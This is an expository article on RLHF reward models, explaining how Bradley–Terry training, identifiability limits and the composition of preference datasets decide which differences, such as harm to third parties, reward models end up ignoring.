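# What reward models learn to ignore, and whether anyone chose it

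## Reward models and the differences they ignore

A reward model is an AI model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score, meant to predict how strongly people would prefer that response to others. Companies that build chatbots use these scores to train them. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm changes the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

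Every reward model gives the same score to answers that differ in many ways. Some of these differences are trivial, and others matter a great deal to somebody. Most research on reward models is about what they reward. It is harder to establish which differences leave the score unchanged, and whether anyone decided that they should, because the score doesn't show what had no effect on it.

RLHF is now only one part of post-training, the work that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In mathematics and programming, developers can often check answers automatically and reward the correct ones. Reward models matter most where no such check exists, such as in advice, explanation and tone.

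### From comparisons to scores

Reward models are trained on a large set of comparisons. An annotator, often a contract worker with written instructions from the developer, sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. Some developers use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and others use an eight-point scale without one. Most then discard the strength of the preference and keep only the winner. Meta used the strength when it trained Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

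A "chosen" response is therefore only better than the alternative shown with it, and Lambert points out that both may be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the choice also depends on influences such as instructions, cultural context and time pressure, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree. Language models now make many of the comparisons instead of people. Leading laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage, according to Lambert, but the mix of human and model-generated preference data behind the latest models is not public.

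To build the reward model, developers usually start from an existing language model and attach a small extra layer. This layer converts the network's internal state at the end of the response into a single number. Training then adjusts the network so that chosen responses score above rejected ones. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

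P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two responses have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% probability of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a probability of about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. The training loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the chosen response scores higher by 1, the loss is 0.31. If the rejected response scores higher by 1, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores to reverse the gap. The scores have no fixed zero because the loss depends only on the gap between them.

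### From scores to a policy

Researchers call the language model that learns from these scores the policy. In each round, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. A penalty limits how far the policy drifts from a frozen copy of itself, called the reference model. Without this penalty, the policy tends to produce text that scores highly but that people do not like.

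Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common algorithm for this step. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used sixteen per prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely. The algorithm never compares responses to different prompts.

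Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, raising the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. It still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but replaces the reward model's score with a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The policy therefore has implicit scores, and we can ask which differences they ignore, as we can with a reward model.

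### Two ways to go wrong

A reward model is invariant to a difference between inputs if that difference doesn't change its score, and sensitive to it if it does. The same terms apply to a policy and its behaviour. Whether invariance or sensitivity is good or bad depends on the difference.

A reward model should ignore some differences between conversations but not others. Suppose a man asks how to get rid of the old paint thinner in his garage. If two answers both tell him, in different words, to seal the tin and take it to the hazardous waste site, nearly everyone would want them to score alike. If he asks in Scots, "How dae I get rid o the auld paint thinner in ma garage?", and gets the first of those answers, the advice is just as good and there is little reason to lower its score, though some people might prefer a reply in Scots. But suppose an answer to his original question tells him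 to tip the thinner into the ditch behind the house, which drains towards a neighbour's well. This empties his garage just as well and takes him less time, but all the harm falls on someone outside the conversation, so the answer should score lower.

A reward model can err by reacting to differences that should not matter or by ignoring differences that should. There is plenty of evidence of the first error. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) changed a few words of an input without altering its meaning, and a leading reward model reversed its ranking of two answers. On mathematics problems, swapping the formats of the right and wrong answers cut one model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more list-like or heavier with jargon. Across these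 changes, the models they tested disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of cases.

Correcting one error can cause the other. A reward model that gave every answer a 5 would be perfectly invariant and useless. Demir and colleagues saw something similar in a policy, a small language model that they first trained on 10,000 prompts whose conversations never mentioned a person. The model treated demographic groups alike but was unhelpful. Reinforcement learning against an ordinary reward model then made it helpful, but also made its answers differ more by race and gender.

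Someone also has to decide which differences should matter. Demir and colleagues built pairs of prompts that differed only in the race or gender of a person mentioned, and a language model sorted them under a policy written with domain experts. It labelled 1,737 pairs invariant, meaning the answer should not change, such as cooking instructions for a black or a white user. It labelled 379 dependent because the correct answer has to change, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers. The remaining 466 were agnostic because either approach seemed acceptable, as with advice before a blind date. The team calls these labels contestable and decided not to release its evaluation rubrics, to avoid presenting them as ground truth. Few would dispute that the ditch should matter in the paint thinner case, but many real cases are as open to disagreement as the blind date.

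### An unchanged score as a value judgement

When two answers get the same score, the optimal RLHF policy keeps their relative odds from the reference model. Lambert derives this policy, which best trades off score against closeness to the reference model. It multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β), up to a common factor, where r is the response's score and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. The odds between any two answers are therefore multiplied by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference between their scores.

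If the waste-site answer and the ditch answer score the same, the multiplier is 1, and the policy recommends the ditch as often, relative to the waste site, as the reference model did. The neighbour's well has no influence. If the ditch answer scores 0.1 higher because it is shorter and more cheerful, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it only a 52.5% chance of being preferred. But with β at 0.05, the odds of the policy giving the ditch answer rather than the waste-site answer rise more than sevenfold. Training would have the same effect if someone had considered the well and decided it was worth nothing.

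When a reward model's score doesn't change with some consideration, the model gives that consideration zero weight, and anything with a weight above zero outweighs it. The unchanged score therefore works as a value judgement, whether or not anyone made that judgement. Whether such a weight counts as a commitment, and whose, is a philosophical question. Real training only approximates the ideal policy, and other stages, such as safety training, may supply the weight that the reward model leaves out.

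### Where invariances come from

Some invariances are trained into reward models deliberately. Wu and colleagues, whose stated aim was to make a reward model indifferent to wording, added a training penalty that grew whenever an answer and its paraphrase received different scores. With the penalty, altering the inputs in a set of difficult chat comparisons lowered the model's accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, instead of 16.6.

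The training loss also makes reward models ignore some differences. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves the gaps between those responses unchanged, so the Bradley–Terry loss does not change either. *Poolwise* (2026), a paper on selecting responses across prompts, shows that rankings within a prompt and accuracy on pairs also stay the same, whereas a reward model trained to reproduce numerical ratings would incur a loss for the shift. If every answer given to the man who writes in Scots were worse than every answer to the same question in standard English, neither the preference data nor GRPO would reflect this, because both only compare answers to the same prompt.

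Demir and colleagues gave a widely used reward model identical responses under two versions of a prompt. The model scored them about 0.24 higher when the prompt described a white person instead of a black person, and about as much higher for a man instead of a woman. This constant difference has no effect on a policy trained with GRPO, which subtracts it. The model also gave a smaller bonus, about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, when the response had been written for the version of the prompt it was scored under. GRPO does not remove this bonus, so training teaches the policy to respond differently depending on the person's race or gender.

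An invariance can also arise because the data never tested the difference. Comparisons carry information about harm to neighbours only if some pairs differ in that harm and the annotators notice it and take it into account. A worker choosing between two disposal tips doesn't know where the ditch leads. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the learned reward as underdetermined outside what the data cover, and warns that those regions become important once a policy is trained against it. For some kinds of difference, there are proofs that no number of comparisons could resolve the ambiguity. The reward model may still respond to a difference that was never tested, since it will give the ditch answer some score, but the comparisons don't constrain whether that score is lower.

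The base model, the language model from which a reward model is built, often fills the gap. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten leading reward models to score single-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, while those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement. Even when the same developer had trained one of each on the same preference data, the top answer was "Love" for one and "Freedom" for the other. The team found the same split in the underlying language models before any reward training. It also trained its own reward models on identical data and found the difference surprisingly durable. These are inherited sensitivities, but the experiment applies to invariances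 as well. Two developers with the same annotators can end up with reward models that give the same consideration different weights, neither of which the annotators chose.

*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) tested three reward models on fixed answers to 127 questions, varying only the description of the user's psychological state. One model gave its highest scores when the user was described as distressed and vulnerable, and another gave its lowest scores for the same user. The paper calls both "accidents of reward model selection". That seems right about the scores, but the finding does not by itself show that a trained policy would treat such users differently, because GRPO removes a shift that affects every answer to a distressed user equally.

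The score alone cannot show which of these origins produced a given invariance, so researchers use several methods to investigate. Proofs establish what comparisons could determine even with unlimited data. Counts over preference datasets show which differences annotators were shown and which ones predicted their choices. In paired tests, researchers change one thing in an input and record whether the score changes. They also examine a model's internal activity for differences that the network represents but the score leaves out. In retraining experiments, they alter the data and check whether the invariance changes too, and in deployed systems they look for harms that no rating recorded. Determining whether anyone intended an invariance requires a different kind of evidence, namely the goals that developers wrote down.

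## What preference comparisons cannot determine

Collecting more comparisons closes some gaps in a reward model, but others would remain even with unlimited comparisons, because two reward models can score answers differently and still predict exactly the same choices. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine its value. Under the Bradley–Terry model, several quantities that people might want to learn from a reward model are not identifiable, sometimes including the weight it gives to the neighbour's well.

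### Scores for different prompts

Adding the same amount to every score for one prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, as the previous section noted, and the amount can differ from prompt to prompt. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, and f(x) for the amount added. The gap between responses A and B is then

[r(x, A) + f(x)] − [r(x, B) + f(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The likelihood that training maximises, which is the product of the Bradley–Terry probabilities of all the annotators' choices, therefore stays the same. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, treats reward functions that differ only in this way as equivalent and proves that they also lead to the same optimal policy.

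Scores for different prompts therefore share no common scale. Suppose a reward model gives 4 to the best answer to the paint thinner question in standard English, and 2 to the best answer to the Scots version. The comparisons give no reason to conclude that the Scots speaker received worse advice. The difference comes from the network's initial weights and from side effects of training on other prompts. Some developers shift the scores so that each prompt's average is zero. This removes the arbitrary offsets but doesn't show how answers to different prompts compare. Annotators could provide that information by comparing such answers directly. The theory in Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, extends easily to such data, but standard datasets pair answers to the same prompt.

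Prompts can still affect what a reward model learns, by changing which answer is better. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of conciseness, which people want more of in a summary than in a short story. Comparisons can reveal this because the prompt changes how much better one answer is than the other. They can also reveal that annotators prefer a reply in Scots when the question is in Scots.

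Comparisons alone also cannot determine the size of a reward gap. A wide gap may mean that annotators care a lot about a difference, or only that they choose very consistently. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) separates the two by dividing the reward by a "temperature", which is high when choices are erratic. Doubling both the reward and the temperature leaves every probability unchanged, so something other than the comparisons has to set the units. The units matter in training because doubling every score has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving the penalty for drifting from the reference model (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, *Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026), so two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can still produce different policies.

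### Which reward functions each kind of data can tell apart

The general theory comes from Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They assume a true reward function generates the data, and they group together reward functions that would generate the same data, because no amount of that data can tell them apart. Their setting is broader than chatbots. An agent moves through a series of states and collects a reward at each step, and annotators compare whole episodes of behaviour or shorter stretches. For each kind of data, they work out how far the reward function could change without changing the data.

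| Data, in unlimited supply | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any stretches of behaviour | Rewards for steps that cannot happen |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Rewards for steps the agent can never reach, and shifts of reward between steps that change every episode's total equally |
| Choices between lotteries over whole episodes | The same, and the overall scale of the reward |
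| Noise-free comparisons of whole episodes | At least as much as choices between lotteries |
| Episodes from an agent that always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states the agent visits, and almost everything about the states it does not |

When a chatbot receives a single score for a complete response, there are no steps to shift reward between. Lamparth and colleagues point out that the shift then reduces to the constant that depends on the prompt. Skalse and colleagues allow only one constant for all starting points, because their annotators also compare episodes that start differently. Chatbot annotators rarely compare answers to different prompts, so their comparisons leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt.

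Noisy comparisons carry more information than perfect ones. If annotators usually choose the waste-site answer over the ditch answer, the percentage who do so determines the size of the Bradley–Terry gap. If they always choose it, any positive gap gives the right order, so the data cannot determine its size. Skalse and colleagues caution that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair many times. In practice, often only one person judges a given pair.

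Whether an ambiguity does any harm depends on how the reward model is used. If every reward function in a group leads to the same result, it doesn't matter which one training finds. The prompt-dependent constant is harmless when the reward model is used to train a policy, but misleading if someone uses the scores to check whether Scots speakers get worse service.

A change of circumstances can turn a harmless ambiguity into a serious one. Suppose we learn a reward function from an agent that avoids pouring chemicals into ditches in a district where half the ditches drain towards wells. Its behaviour shows that pouring chemicals into a ditch is bad on average. One reward function might penalise only the pollution of wells, and another might penalise the use of any ditch equally, and both would explain the behaviour equally well. In a district where every ditch leads to a well, the two functions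 would assign different penalties to the same action. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for demonstrations and some related kinds of data, the learned reward can take any value at all wherever the consequences of actions have changed. When the new situations barely overlap with the old ones, the result depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some solutions over others.

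### A reward with two weights

Reward models have to use features of the text to generalise from the pairs annotators compared to answers nobody has judged. The last layer of a typical reward model multiplies each feature by a weight and sums the results. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, show that fitting these weights amounts to logistic regression on the differences between two responses' features. The comparisons therefore cannot identify the weight of a feature that has the same value in both responses of every pair.

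Two features are enough to see the consequences. Let the score be

r = a × clarity − b × harm

where harm means harm to a third party. Suppose the annotators' own weights are a = 1 and b = 2, so that they would give up two points of clarity to spare a neighbour one point of harm. The ditch answer is one point clearer than the waste-site answer and one point more harmful. Its score is 1 − 2 = −1 relative to the waste-site answer, and annotators would choose it 27% of the time.

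Now suppose that the two responses in every training pair do equal harm. The difference in harm is zero, so b drops out of the likelihood. Annotators who care strongly about protecting the neighbour produce the same data as annotators who do not care. Each training step changes b in proportion to the difference in harm, so b stays at its initial value. If it starts at 0, the trained reward model ignores harm and gives the ditch answer a 73% chance of being preferred. If it starts at 2, perhaps because the base model already represented harm as bad, the chance is 27%. Many developers also use regularisation, a penalty on large weights, which pulls b towards 0 wherever it started because the comparisons have no effect on b.

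The other troublesome case is a dataset in which harm varies, but always together with clarity. Say that careful writers produced some of the answers and careless writers the rest, so that each extra point of clarity comes with one point less harm. The gap between two responses is then (a + b) times the difference in clarity. With enough comparisons, training finds that a + b = 3, but it cannot find how the 3 divides. Ordinary gradient descent, the usual training method, raises both weights by equal amounts until their sum is right, so the starting values decide the rest:

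| Starting weights (clarity, harm) | Final weights (clarity, harm) | Predicted preference for the ditch answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 | 50% |
| 1, 0 | 2, 1 | 73% |
| 0, 1 | 1, 2 | 27% |

All three reward models fit the training data equally well. The last matches the annotators, but only by luck. Starting the weights at zero gives the ditch and the waste site the same reward, and so does adding a light penalty on large weights.

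The weights also depend on how strongly the network represents each feature. If its internal signal for harm is a tenth as strong as its signal for clarity, training from zero gives clarity a weight of about 2.97 and harm an effective weight of about 0.03. The reward model is then close to invariant to harm, even though every annotator cared about it. Such differences in signal strength would be one way for base models to influence reward models trained on identical data, as they did in the experiments by Christian and colleagues.

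Held-out test pairs from the same source would not expose the problem, because harm and clarity are correlated there too. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) uses the term "reward misidentification" for cases in which a learned reward has low test error but leads to poor behaviour once a policy optimises it.

More comparisons of the same kind do not help either. Zhu and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated weights shrinks as the dataset grows, but they measure that error only along the directions in which training pairs differ. If harm never differs within a pair, their guarantee does not cover the weight on harm. They also construct cases in which a policy that maximises the best-fitting reward keeps performing badly however large the dataset is. They propose a pessimistic policy instead, which maximises the lowest reward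 consistent with the data and so penalises answers unlike those the annotators compared. In the first version of the example, this policy would avoid the ditch as long as a large weight on harm remained plausible. It would be just as likely to avoid an answer that helped the neighbour in an unfamiliar way, because the data do not determine the sign of the weight.

Identifying both weights requires pairs in which harm varies independently of clarity. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that perfect correlation is unrealistic, but they found that strong correlation also reduces accuracy. They used responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with separate ratings for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated preference labels from a known rule, weighted one quarter on truthfulness and three quarters on instruction-following, and varied the correlation between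 the two ratings in the training data. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation fell from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where the two ratings favored different responses, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63. Unlimited data would separate the two ratings at any of these correlations, so the experiment shows how close a finite dataset can come to the theoretical failure.

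In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on data from two groups of simulated labellers. One group judged helpfulness and saw only ordinary requests, while the other judged harmlessness and saw only prompts meant to elicit harmful behaviour. They then tested whether the models could predict each group's judgements on the other group's prompts. All three model designs scored just under 55%, barely better than guessing. Accuracy improved once the training data included some of the missing combinations of group and prompt type.

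### What the policy does with an ignored difference

The formula for the optimal policy, which the previous section took from Lambert, follows from a short calculation. For a single prompt, let π(y) be the policy's probability of giving response y and π₀(y) the reference model's. Training seeks the policy that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The first sum is the average score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and β sets its price. The probabilities must add up to 1, and a Lagrange multiplier λ enforces this. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

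r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) shows that it is proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β). The constant of proportionality is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels when we divide one response's probability by another's:

π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

This rule explains why, as the previous section showed, equally scored answers keep their odds from the reference model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this holds for every value of β, so weakening the penalty does not improve the odds of the less likely answer. If the reward model ignores a difference between two answers, their relative odds therefore depend on the reference model's earlier training.

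The optimal policy can give two answers more often while keeping the odds between them the same. Suppose the reference model gives the waste-site answer 20% of the time, the ditch answer 2% and less useful answers the remaining 78%. The reward model ignores harm and scores both disposal answers 0.2 above the rest. With β at 0.05, the optimal policy gives the waste-site answer about 85% of the time and the ditch answer about 8.5%. The odds are still ten to one, but the man gets the ditch answer about four times as often.

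A small departure from an exact tie can also change the odds enormously. A lead of 0.1, which multiplied the odds about sevenfold in the previous section's example, multiplies them by more than 10⁴³ when β is 0.001, a setting that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common. So an ignored difference stays where earlier training left it only if it is uncorrelated with everything that raises the reward. In the two-weight example with b = 0 and a = 1, the ditch answer scores one point higher for its clarity. Optimising against this reward model therefore makes the policy more harmful, even though the reward model is perfectly invariant to harm.

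Actual training can depart from this optimum. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyses training that only tries to increase average reward. Each outcome's update is proportional to its current probability, so when two outcomes score equally and above average, the likelier one gains more probability. In the paper's experiment on a small grid with several equally rewarded regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one of them. A KL penalty opposes this drift, but its strength needs careful tuning. The network may also be unable to represent the optimal policy, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that training with a small β will then tend to collapse onto a narrow set of answers. In both cases, a difference that the reward model ignores could grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to anyone's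 preferences.

### What the proofs assume

Skalse and colleagues assume unlimited data and annotators who choose exactly as the model of choice prescribes, but neither assumption holds. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), which studies learning from demonstrations, argues that no realistic model of how preferences produce behaviour will ever be free of error. Even data that fit the model would leave some questions open. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers annotators who attend to only some of the differences between two answers and otherwise fall back on habits, such as favouring concise answers. A Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce such a habit perfectly, and without further assumptions one cannot tell from the choices whether they reflect a habit or a considered preference. Annotators might therefore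 disown even a weight that can be identified from their choices, and the problem is worse when they see only part of what happened.

Other departures from the theory help. The two-weight example treats the features as fixed, but a real reward model adjusts its features during training. If it represents harm to neighbours much as it represents harm to users, pairs that differ in harm to users will also teach it something about harm to neighbours. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that their conditions for identifying preferences are sufficient but not necessary, and that data from several sources can make up for gaps in any one.

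*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) takes the view that RLHF can produce useful policies, but that its learned reward is only partly identified and does not measure welfare without further assumptions. The proofs show that a reward model can fit its comparisons perfectly and still ignore something every annotator cares about, but they don't show how often this happens. That depends partly on how many real preference datasets lack the necessary variation.

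## Analyses of preference data

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the necessary variation real preference datasets contain. It calls a preference measurable if the two responses annotators compare differ in the relevant feature, and expressed if that difference predicts which response they choose. If every answer about paint thinner recommends the waste site, a preference against harming the neighbour is not measurable. If some answers recommend the ditch and annotators pick them as often as the others, the preference is measurable but not expressed.

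A reward model could end up ignoring harm if the responses being compared don't differ in harm, or if they do differ but annotators' choices don't depend on it. Only in the second case do the labels push the model's weight on harm towards zero, so only then can we trace the model's invariance to harm to what annotators did.

### From response pairs to named features

Movva and colleagues analysed seven public datasets without deciding in advance which differences to look for. They started with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (1,536 in this case) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They embedded both responses in each pair and subtracted one list from the other. The result records how the responses differ, but a reader can't interpret its individual numbers.

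A sparse autoencoder makes this difference readable. It is a small network that rewrites each list as a few active features, and training adjusts it until those features reproduce the original list as closely as possible. The team trained one for each dataset, with 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A feature is positive when response A shows more of something and negative when response B does. The annotators' choices play no part in this step, so the features describe only what was measurable. (Researchers also apply sparse autoencoders to a reward model's own activity, which a later section covers.)

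Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and proposes a name, such as "uses emojis". Another model sees only the name and marks which response in each of 300 other pairs fits it better. The team keeps the feature if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features pass this test, compared with 4.9 when a standard statistical method, principal component analysis, replaces the autoencoder. The names are still approximate, and Movva and colleagues advise treating them as a starting point for reading the examples.

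Only the last step uses the annotators' choices. For each feature, the team fits

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The coefficient β measures the expressed preference. Including ℓ stops a feature that merely accompanies long answers from taking credit for their length. The team reports each result as a change in win rate, meaning how far the predicted chance of being chosen moves, at equal length, when a response has more of the feature than its rival instead of less.

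The features predict choices fairly well. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they average 0.672, while a reward model fine-tuned on the same data averages 0.766. The features capture about 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, and 84% of the improvement available from the full embeddings. Their share of the reward model's improvement ranges from 93% on LMArena, a public website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, to 30% on HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. The named features therefore miss most of what a reward model learns from HH-RLHF.

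The analysis omits some information that would matter for the paint thinner example. The team removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is right. The main analysis also embeds responses without their prompts, so it would miss any harm that depends on what the user said about the ditch. Its 32 features cover only the most common differences. With 128 features, the team found 72 distinct ones in one dataset instead of 24. A difference absent from the list may still be present in some pairs.

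### What annotators had to choose between

How a dataset's responses are generated largely determines what its preference data can measure. PRISM, an academic dataset, and Community Alignment, a larger one from Meta, both asked annotators to start "values-guided" conversations. PRISM drew its responses independently from 21 language models. Movva and colleagues found that these responses differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with a topic such as abortion at all. For Community Alignment, Meta had a single model write several responses together, with instructions to represent diverse values. Those responses differed in content, such as whether they discussed social justice or the environment. PRISM can show whether people want a chatbot to answer a question about religion, but it contains much less evidence about which values the answer should reflect.

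*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Community Alignment, measured how much ordinary sampling leaves out. Its survey of 15,000 people in five countries found wide variation along two dimensions taken from research on global values, one from secular to traditional values and the other from self-expression to survival (an emphasis on economic and physical security). The researchers then sampled sets of four responses to everyday prompts from each of 21 models. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional response, and 30% contained one that emphasised survival. Asking for four responses with diverse values in a single prompt raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

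They also tested whether the missing variation affects training. GPT-4o relabelled the PRISM comparisons, always choosing the response closer to one given value, such as traditional values. The team fine-tuned models on these labels and asked GPT-4o whether their answers reflected the value better than the original model's. GPT-4o preferred the fine-tuned models' answers little more than half the time when the training data used PRISM's own responses, and about 70–90% of the time when it used responses from the diverse-values prompt. GPT-4o supplied the labels in both cases, so the difference came from the responses. The team fine-tuned policies and did not train separate reward models, but a reward model trained on the same pairs would also have too little variation to learn from.

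### What their choices followed

Once a difference is measurable, the regression estimates its effect on choices. These are some of the effects that Movva and colleagues found:

| Dataset | What one response did more than the other | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refused the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Used headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Engaged with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
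| HH-RLHF | Expressed uncertainty or deflected | −14 |
| PRISM | Declined to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserted a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasised sustainability | −34 |
| Community Alignment | Made the answer depend on the person's circumstances | +1 |

Annotators tended to prefer refusals in HH-RLHF and reject them in LMArena. Movva and colleagues read the LMArena examples and confirmed that the feature picked out proper refusals of toxic requests, often paired with an answer that complied. Visitors overwhelmingly chose the answer that complied. Developers often combine datasets, and Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may then cancel out. A reward model trained on both datasets could become nearly indifferent to refusals, even though neither group of annotators was indifferent.

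The team tested the effect of the LMArena labels by changing them. A reward model trained on the original data answered only 8.9% of the safety questions correctly in RewardBench 2, a standard test on which guessing would score 25%. The team found the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, switched the chosen and rejected responses, and retrained the model. Accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss elsewhere. This is firmer evidence than a regression coefficient because the team intervened on the labels, but it doesn't isolate refusal as the cause, since the relabelled pairs also differed in how toxic the other answer was.

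The 34-point penalty on sustainability is harder to interpret. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that the sustainability advice was off topic. Someone who asked for elegant outfits for a formal event was told to rent or buy second-hand, and a beginner who wanted to build a website was told about hosts that run on renewable energy. The instruction to write responses with diverse values may have led to these irrelevant mentions of sustainability. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

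In that case, mentioning the environment and straying from the question went together in the data, much as harm and clarity did in the two-weight example. A reward model could fit the choices by penalising either. A model that penalised any mention of the environment might mark down the waste-site answer, even though the environment is central to it. But irrelevance may not fully explain the penalty, since its size also varied with annotators' politics and country.

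A small average effect can mean that annotators are indifferent or that they disagree. In Community Alignment, the average effect of emphasising outdoor activities was close to zero and varied little between annotators, which suggests indifference. Annotators on the whole strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. If a group like that were larger, the opposing preferences could cancel out, and a reward model would learn to ignore something that nearly everyone cared about.

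Replacing human annotators with language models changes which answers are preferred. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) applied the same method to choices made by three language models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were less favourable than people to answers that fulfilled harmful requests, by about six percentage points of win rate. The named features captured less than half of the predictable part of the models' choices. Predictions based on these features scored between 0.61 and 0.66 on the scale where 0.5 is guessing, while networks trained directly to predict the choices scored between 0.81 and 0.84.

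### Comparing rewards with stated aims

None of this reveals which effects the developers wanted. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, began with the stated aims of HH-RLHF, helpfulness and harmlessness, and called them target features. They called 17 others spoiler features, meaning features that a reward model picks up unintentionally. GPT-4 Turbo marked nearly all of them as present or absent in each of the dataset's 321,600 responses. The team then fitted the reward model's scores to these marks:

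score = constant for the prompt + sum of (feature imprint × mark) + error

A feature's imprint is how many points the score rises when a response has that feature and all other features are equal. The constant accounts for whatever the two responses to a prompt share.

Revel and colleagues compared two versions of an openly available reward model, one trained without HH-RLHF and one trained with it. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the version without the dataset and 2.09 in the version with it, so the first scored harmless answers lower and the second scored them higher. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, which means eloquent answers still scored higher, though eloquence was not one of the dataset's aims. The eloquence result is less secure because two other language models often disagreed with GPT-4 Turbo about which answers were eloquent, while all three largely agreed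 on harmlessness.

Calling a feature a "spoiler" doesn't mean a reward model should ignore it. The 17 spoilers include breaches of privacy and sexually explicit content, which the trained model penalised and many developers would want it to penalise. Revel and colleagues chose the list by reading the data, and say such lists should depend on the dataset and on expert knowledge. The list is their own classification, not a record of what Anthropic intended.

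SEAL also suggests that many HH-RLHF pairs hold little information about helpfulness and harmlessness, the qualities the dataset was meant to capture. In 73% of pairs, GPT-4 Turbo gave both responses the same marks for these qualities. The marks were yes-or-no and missed differences of degree, so the true share of pairs with no difference is probably lower. In 26% of pairs, the trained reward model gave a higher score to the response that annotators had rejected. Some of these may be labelling errors, because GPT-4 Turbo also tended to disagree with the annotators on those pairs.

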